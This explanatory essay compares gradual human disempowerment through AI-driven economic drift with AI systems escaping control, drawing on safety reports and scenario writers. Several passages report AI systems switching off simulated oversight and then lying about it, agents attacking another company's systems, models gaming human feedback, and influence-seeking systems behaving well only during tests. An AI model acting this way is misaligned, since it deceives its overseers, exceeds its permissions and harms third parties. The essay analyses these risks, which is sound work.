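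Catalini and colleagues expect checking to get harder. The cost of a check rises with the time it takes for a mistake to show and falls with the checker's experience. Juniors gain experience by doing routine work, which agents take over first. If people spent half as much time on routine work and got no other practice in its place, their experience would eventually halve and checks would cost twice as much. Experts also speed up their own replacement, because companies can use their corrections as training data. An expert who refuses to provide corrections gains little, since a competitor will sell theirs instead.

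Companies may then use AI to check AI. This is cheap, but a checker trained on similar data is likely to miss the same mistakes, so companies record more checking while alignment falls.

Several things could counter these forces. Better monitoring tools would show experts what agents are doing, simulations could give juniors the practice they no longer get at work, and designers could make agents behave cautiously when nobody can check them. People could also spend more time on oversight. In the model, alignment settles at T/(T + ηΔm), where T is the share of human time spent on oversight and η is how readily agents drift. If the gap Δm is 0.4 and η is 1, alignment settles at 0.2 when people spend 10 per cent of their time on oversight, and at about 0.56 when they spend half.

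These numbers only illustrate the formula, because nobody has measured η. The formula can also understate the danger. If agents can do 40 per cent of tasks and people can check only the other 60 per cent, the gap is −20 points. The model treats a negative gap as zero, so it predicts no drift even though nobody can check anything the agents do. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, but expect automation to grow faster than affordable checking.

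Their argument about incentives doesn't depend on the formula, and it is convincing when others bear the harm, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But liability is less effective than the model implies. Knight Capital itself bore the loss from its faulty software, and it still hadn't checked its eighth server.

### How much work people have handed over

AI could do far more work than people have given it. Catalini and colleagues cite an index by Chopra and others in which the skills that AI shares with workers account for 11.7 per cent of the value of US wages. The skills for which Chopra and others could observe actual adoption account for 2.2 per cent. Overlap in skills doesn't mean AI can do a whole job. Both figures date from 2025, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

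Anthropic reported in September 2025 that users of its Claude app handed over a complete task, with little further discussion, in 39 per cent of conversations, up from 27 per cent about eight months earlier. In 77 per cent of cases, businesses that built Claude into their own software used it mainly to automate tasks. These figures cover only what people did with Claude, not all their work. Even in Anthropic's own AI research, people were still involved in all the work.

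Some companies, Klarna among them, have also decided to take work back from AI.

Employment has changed most clearly for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people used AI mainly to automate tasks. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19 per cent but found no widespread displacement. The fall fits the prediction that juniors lose their training first, but it could also partly reflect technology companies cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

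Most of the people whose work gives them influence still have their jobs, but employment figures would not show whether they have lost any of that influence. A benefits officer who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as employed. A better measure would be how often officials overrule the software and how often those decisions stand.

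## How the claim relates to arguments about AI systems escaping control

People who warn about losing control of AI usually mean that the AI itself would escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, for this to happen, the systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, they must tend to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity.

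A footnote separates this "active" loss of control from a "passive" kind, in which people lose control because they rely on AI for so many decisions. Gradual disempowerment is passive in this sense, and the definition fits it badly because every AI system in an automated economy could do what its owner asked and stop when told to, even while no one controlled the economy as a whole.

Two arguments describe different ways people could lose control. In one, which can be called the escape argument, a capable AI system has goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. In the other, the drift argument, feedback, dependence and competition remove people's influence without any machine intending anything.

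### Premise by premise

| Premise | Escape argument | Drift argument |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Deceive its overseers, carry out long plans and survive attempts to stop it | Do most work more cheaply than people |
| What AI aims at | Something its makers did not intend | Whatever its owner asks for |
| Why people give it power | It is useful, and their rivals use it | It is useful, and their rivals use it |
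| Why nobody corrects the result | The AI prevents it | Rivals would overtake anyone who tried, and people depend on the AI |

The arguments differ most over what AI aims at. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways a system can acquire an unintended goal. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

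Correcting a system that has the wrong goal will usually make it achieve less of that goal, so a system that plans well would have a reason to prevent correction. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

The drift argument requires none of this. A reader can accept either argument and reject the other, because the drift argument would apply even if AI had no unintended goals, and the escape argument would apply even if nearly everyone still had a job.

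The drift and escape arguments also require different capabilities. An AI system that keeps a company's accounts cheaply need not be able to deceive an auditor. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI had shown the capabilities needed for escape only in rudimentary forms and in laboratories, where it usually failed or was caught. This was no objection to the drift argument, which does not depend on those capabilities. By July, AI agents at OpenAI had attacked another company's systems, which weakened the report's conclusion as an objection to the escape argument. The attack did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because people were able to regain control.

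The two arguments share the premise that people give AI access to things that matter. The report says that economic incentives and the hope of a lasting advantage affect these decisions, and that competitors may cut back on safeguards that take time or money. Without competition, the drift argument would lose most of its force, because a company or country could keep people in charge without falling behind. The escape argument would still hold, because a laboratory with no rivals could still train a system with the wrong goals. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has nevertheless said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, because people could otherwise opt out.

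The usual sceptical replies also do not apply equally to escape and drift. Some experts expect that AI will never be capable enough to escape, and others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Such monitoring would not prevent drift, because each system would be doing what its owner wanted and the monitors would find nothing wrong.

Chin and colleagues report that the philosopher Adam Bales divides human disempowerment into three mechanisms. AI may exercise power over people (domination), undermine their power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Only domination clearly requires AI that acts against people. The other two could happen with or without such AI, so an observer who saw people losing influence might not know whether AI had escaped control or a socio-technical system had become self-reinforcing.

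### Corporations as slow AI

In December 2017 two science fiction writers argued that corporations were already something like misaligned AI. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk to a hackers' congress, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" because they are artificial, have goals, and replace any employee who stops performing, including the chief executive. AI theorists use "instrumental convergence" to mean that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same means, such as money or power. Stross applies this idea to companies, which may make electric cars or sell life insurance but must all earn revenue or disappear.

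He adds that industries can form a larger system with effects none of them seeks. Carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers together support a form of transport in which accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year.

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) began with Elon Musk's example of an AI system that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought that technology companies already behaved this way, and that their owners imagined AI would behave as they did. He found it ironic that a society that had failed to teach corporations ethics was proposing to create "friendly" AI. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he later said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use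 it.

Scott Alexander, who wrote about Moloch, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and future AI could both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value. The people at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on this. He thought this similarity was no reason to dismiss AI risk, just as the similarity between stars and fusion power stations is no reason to think fusion power is impossible.

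Alexander is right that if corporations escape people's intentions, it is more believable that other artificial systems could too. Some of his readers answered that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had said little about AI. One added that the two worries belong together, because companies that put money first are the most likely to build very capable AI. That version of Chiang's point seems sound. It links the two arguments because competition between companies, which drives drift, also influences how carefully they train systems that might escape.

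Companies are a limited guide to how AI would behave. They run on people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or leave. Employees also think at human speed, and adding more of them does not make a company much better at solving a single problem. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted online on their moves, though a computer had beaten him two years earlier. A company also cannot make a thousand exact copies of itself overnight, and courts can fine it, dissolve it or imprison its directors.

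Stross credits regulation with giving cars seat belts and crumple zones, so his main example shows people correcting a slow AI. He thinks regulators now fail because industries capture them and because they act too late. Capture often happens because the only people who understand a complex technology come from the companies that sell it. As an example of lateness, the European Union's rule on website cookies would have been useful between 1993 and 1996 but arrived in 2011. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, had observed that the web went through five years' worth of change in each calendar year, which would make the rule 75 to 90 years late.

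Most of these limits would weaken if companies replaced their staff with AI. Stross had already noticed that companies relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half and were now automating quickly. A company without staff would still be subject to the law, but it would no longer be slow, and nobody inside it could object. People have more or less controlled corporations for a long time, but that is reassuring only about corporations staffed by people.

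### Scenarios by Christiano and Critch

Two earlier scenarios connected escape with drift. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano told a story in two parts and rejected the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. Suppose that a police force trains an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system could do this by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. Wells Fargo's staff had already done something similar by opening fake customer accounts, but people could discover those. Christiano feared that as AI improved, people would no longer reason well enough to distinguish improvements in the measurements from improvements in their lives. They would gradually lose their influence without any system rebelling.

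In the second part, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, as economies and ecosystems do. A system that seeks influence has good reason to behave well during tests, so the tests favour it along with systems that are really well behaved. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might then cause many automated systems to fail at once, and people would be unable to regain control.

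This second part belongs to the escape argument, but the AI gains power through ordinary delegation rather than a sudden coup. The parts also work together, because people who judge their institutions only by measures that AI has learned to satisfy are unlikely to notice which systems are accumulating influence.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch went further and described several ways humanity could die out because of AI without any single person or machine being the cause. In his "production web", companies adopt software that helps managers and then replaces them, and companies that are slow to automate fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing come to trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without anyone outside the group. Each tries to maximise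 production. People are better off at first, but by the time they realise these companies are using up things people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

Critch called the cause a "robust agent-agnostic process," one whose outcome hardly depends on which agents do which part. If one company in the web behaved better, another would take its business. Ford's chairman had reasoned the same way about SUVs.

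Christiano questioned this in the discussion below the post. He argued that a company whose AI acted in its shareholders' interests would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. He asked when such a company would start using its resources against those shareholders. If it never did, the disaster would require misaligned AI, and competition would be only a background condition.

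He did not think this made delegation safe. Later that year he told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that it would be too late to change course once people had delegated all their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be strong enough to stop them from reversing the change. The first reason comes from the drift argument and the second from the escape argument.

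Later authors have mostly separated the causes of risk that these scenarios combined. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, part of a textbook on AI safety, divide them into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects that emerge from collective behaviour even if no AI system behaves badly. They tell the production web story in an appendix of forecasting scenarios. In 2025, Kulveit and his co-authors extended the account of systemic effects, which had mainly concerned companies, to culture and the state. Separating the causes helps researchers to say which problem they are working on, but Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to involve several.

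### Would aligned AI be enough?

Christiano's question can be answered without assuming misaligned AI. Suppose that each of the thousand farmers on Alexander's polluted lake employs a perfectly loyal AI manager. A manager loyal only to its owner's farm income will switch off that farm's filter, and if all the managers do this, every farm earns nothing, even though each manager was loyal. Similarly, AI managers loyal only to their shareholders' income could pollute the air that all the shareholders breathe.

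But loyal managers could also negotiate a binding agreement to keep the filters on, which would raise each farm's income from nothing to $700 a month. AI could make such agreements much cheaper to draft and monitor, but it could not by itself force a farmer to join, and each farmer would prefer to stay out while the other 999 signed.

Whether aligning AI would also solve the drift problem depends largely on whose intentions it is aligned with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes misalignment as a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. If researchers learned to align AI with society as a whole, they would also have solved most of the drift problem. But there is no agreed way to establish what society intends, and a company that sells AI to other companies has more reason to make it serve those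 customers than society.

Making AI systems reliably obedient, which is a narrower kind of alignment, might speed up drift. A hospital that does not trust its AI system keeps doctors to check it. If engineers made the system reliably obedient, the hospital would have one less reason to employ those doctors.

Ending drift would not prevent AI systems from escaping control either. A treaty requiring people to make the final decisions in every company would not stop a model from learning unintended behavior in training. But it would give researchers more time to find the problem and leave more people able to act on their findings.

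### Machinery that maintains itself

Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that aligned AI would fail to protect people in the long run, however well its makers did their work. They call the process substrate-needs convergence. It has four steps:

1. People build learning machinery that is self-sufficient, meaning that it can make and replace its own parts without them.
2. The parts affect their surroundings in countless ways. Whatever effects help parts to last or multiply become more common, whether or not anything intended them. This is evolution by natural selection.
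3. Machines and living things need different physical conditions, so selection favours surroundings that suit machines and would eventually kill people.
4. No control system can prevent this, because it can sense, model and correct only a small share of the effects on which selection works.

Few people would dispute that the machinery would evolve if its parts varied, copied themselves and differed in how well they lasted. The third step of Ellen and Landry's argument is less certain, because it requires the machinery to keep spreading until sealed spaces no longer contain it. Chip factories already use temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, but they keep them inside sealed equipment.

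Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step. Ellen reasons that control and evolution both work by feedback, but evolution works through every physical effect of the machinery, while control works only through the effects it can measure and model. On this argument, control reaches a smaller share of the effects as the machinery gains more parts. The argument resembles the popular version of Ashby's law and has the same gap, because a controller can succeed without tracking every effect. A thermostat ignores nearly everything that happens in a house and still keeps it warm. Similarly, a controller meant to protect people would only need to keep a limited number of conditions, such as the temperature and the oxygen in the air, within bounds.

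Ellen replies that critics must first show that harmful selection is simple enough for the machinery to model and correct. That is a fair demand of someone who claims the machinery would be safe. But Ellen and Landry claim that safety is impossible, so they must show that no controller could succeed. One reader of their work thought they had asserted this more than proved it.

Mitchell Porter, who debated Ellen online, thought that success would depend on the minds and the world in question. He suggested that very intelligent machines could keep a safe arrangement going for an immensely long time by using many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If five independent safeguards each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all five failing that year would be 1 in a quadrillion. Ellen answered that redundancy works for machines such as aircraft in stable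 conditions, but that learning machinery keeps changing in ways its original safeguards were not built for. In that case the safeguards would not be independent, because a single change could defeat all of them. If the chance of this were 1 in 100,000 each year, the risk would be about 1 per cent over a thousand years and close to certainty over a million. Ellen's answer is therefore much stronger over evolutionary periods than over the next few centuries.

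Porter also offered a counterexample. India's Hindu majority could use its cattle for meat and mostly doesn't, so a more intelligent species can hold back collectively from exploiting another. Perhaps a civilisation of machines could have a similar culture. Ellen made several replies:

- Hinduism is about 4,000 years old, which is very short in evolutionary terms.
- Cows and people are both mammals and need nearly the same surroundings.
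- People gain from living cows, for instance by milking them.
- A person who eats meat stops growing at adult size, but machinery could go on growing.
- Restraint among machines would have to be practically universal to keep people alive.

The replies about shared needs and milk are good. Indians give up fairly little by showing restraint towards cows, and as another participant pointed out, this restraint lets a family without enough land keep a cow that grazes on other people's land.

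The claim about universal restraint is more doubtful. Suppose one machine in a million ignores the rule, and its kind grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest. The rule-breakers would make up half of all machines after about 276 years, which supports Ellen. But they would be less than 1 per cent of the total for the first 184 years, which would give the other machines time to find and stop them. India doesn't rely on universal goodwill to protect cows either. Most of its states restrict or ban their slaughter, and people who want to sell beef mainly sell buffalo.

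No machinery can yet do without people, who still mine the metals, build the chip factories and run the power stations. The argument's most practical consequence is therefore that people should be very reluctant to build machinery that can. One can accept this without accepting that control is impossible.

### AI as a social technology

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject as a category error the premise that AI systems are becoming agents with goals. They class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a social technology, a systematic way of reorganising relations between people. A language model, for example, connects its users with the people who wrote its training texts.

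Such technologies work by simplifying. Prices and government forms leave out nearly everything about how a product was made or who is filling in the form. This lets millions of strangers coordinate, but it does harm when the missing details matter. AI models have the same weakness because developers train them to perform well on average, at the expense of rare cases. A claimant with unusual circumstances may do worse with an AI system than with an experienced clerk, and the system may give no sign that it can't handle the case reliably.

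This view opposes the escape argument but has much in common with the drift argument. Farrell and Shalizi write that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, yet often seem monstrous to the people they harm, and have replaced older ways of life with vast systems that often operate without regard for individuals. They think the "Singularity", when machines are supposed to transform human life, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They expect messier outcomes than either complete human control or complete loss of it.

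The 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits poorly with their view of agents, because the AI agents involved carried out a series of steps that nobody had asked for. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whether or not the agents had intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception and similar capabilities by observable behaviour and makes no assumption about consciousness, so the argument that AI systems could escape control does not depend on machines having a mind.

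Farrell and Shalizi could reply that the attack also had an institutional history, since people at OpenAI designed the test, chose what to reward and left flaws in the software around it. That is true and a good reason to study how AI companies work, but it doesn't show that future systems will be easy to stop.

The computer scientist Cal Newport is more dismissive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, the most extreme versions of the escape argument fail. But the drift argument does not require superintelligence, only AI that is good and cheap enough for companies to prefer it to staff.

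### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society greatly but over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how quickly organisations can change the way they work. Factories took about 40 years to make full use of electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

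They answer the escape argument by saying that a company will not give AI important decisions until the system has proved reliable in less important ones. They also think that alignment is only one means of control. Engineers can limit what a system has permission to do, monitor it and build in switches that stop it, as they do with other dangerous machines. They answer the drift argument by saying that people can choose how fast to adopt AI, and that much human work will consist of directing and checking it.

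The economy in 2026 fits this fairly well. Researchers found young workers losing ground in the most exposed jobs but no widespread displacement, and Klarna took back some of the work it had given to AI. Institutions also acted. The US government held back two companies' models, and OpenAI suspended training, repaired its systems and started again.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the AI companies themselves less well. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research within six months, so AI spread far faster there than electric motors did through factories. OpenAI's agents were able to attack an outside company before anyone had shown that the agents could be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor could call this a failure to apply ordinary precautions, and OpenAI's remedies were ordinary ones. But they had expected companies to take such precautions before giving AI that much power,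 and competition gave OpenAI a reason not to wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about drift will take longer to test, because it concerns hospitals, banks and ministries more than AI companies. It would be in doubt if, within a few years, such organisations began handing over decisions and found they could not take them back. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on institutions that can check what companies tell them. Outside reviewers of OpenAI and Anthropic have so far done this only partly.
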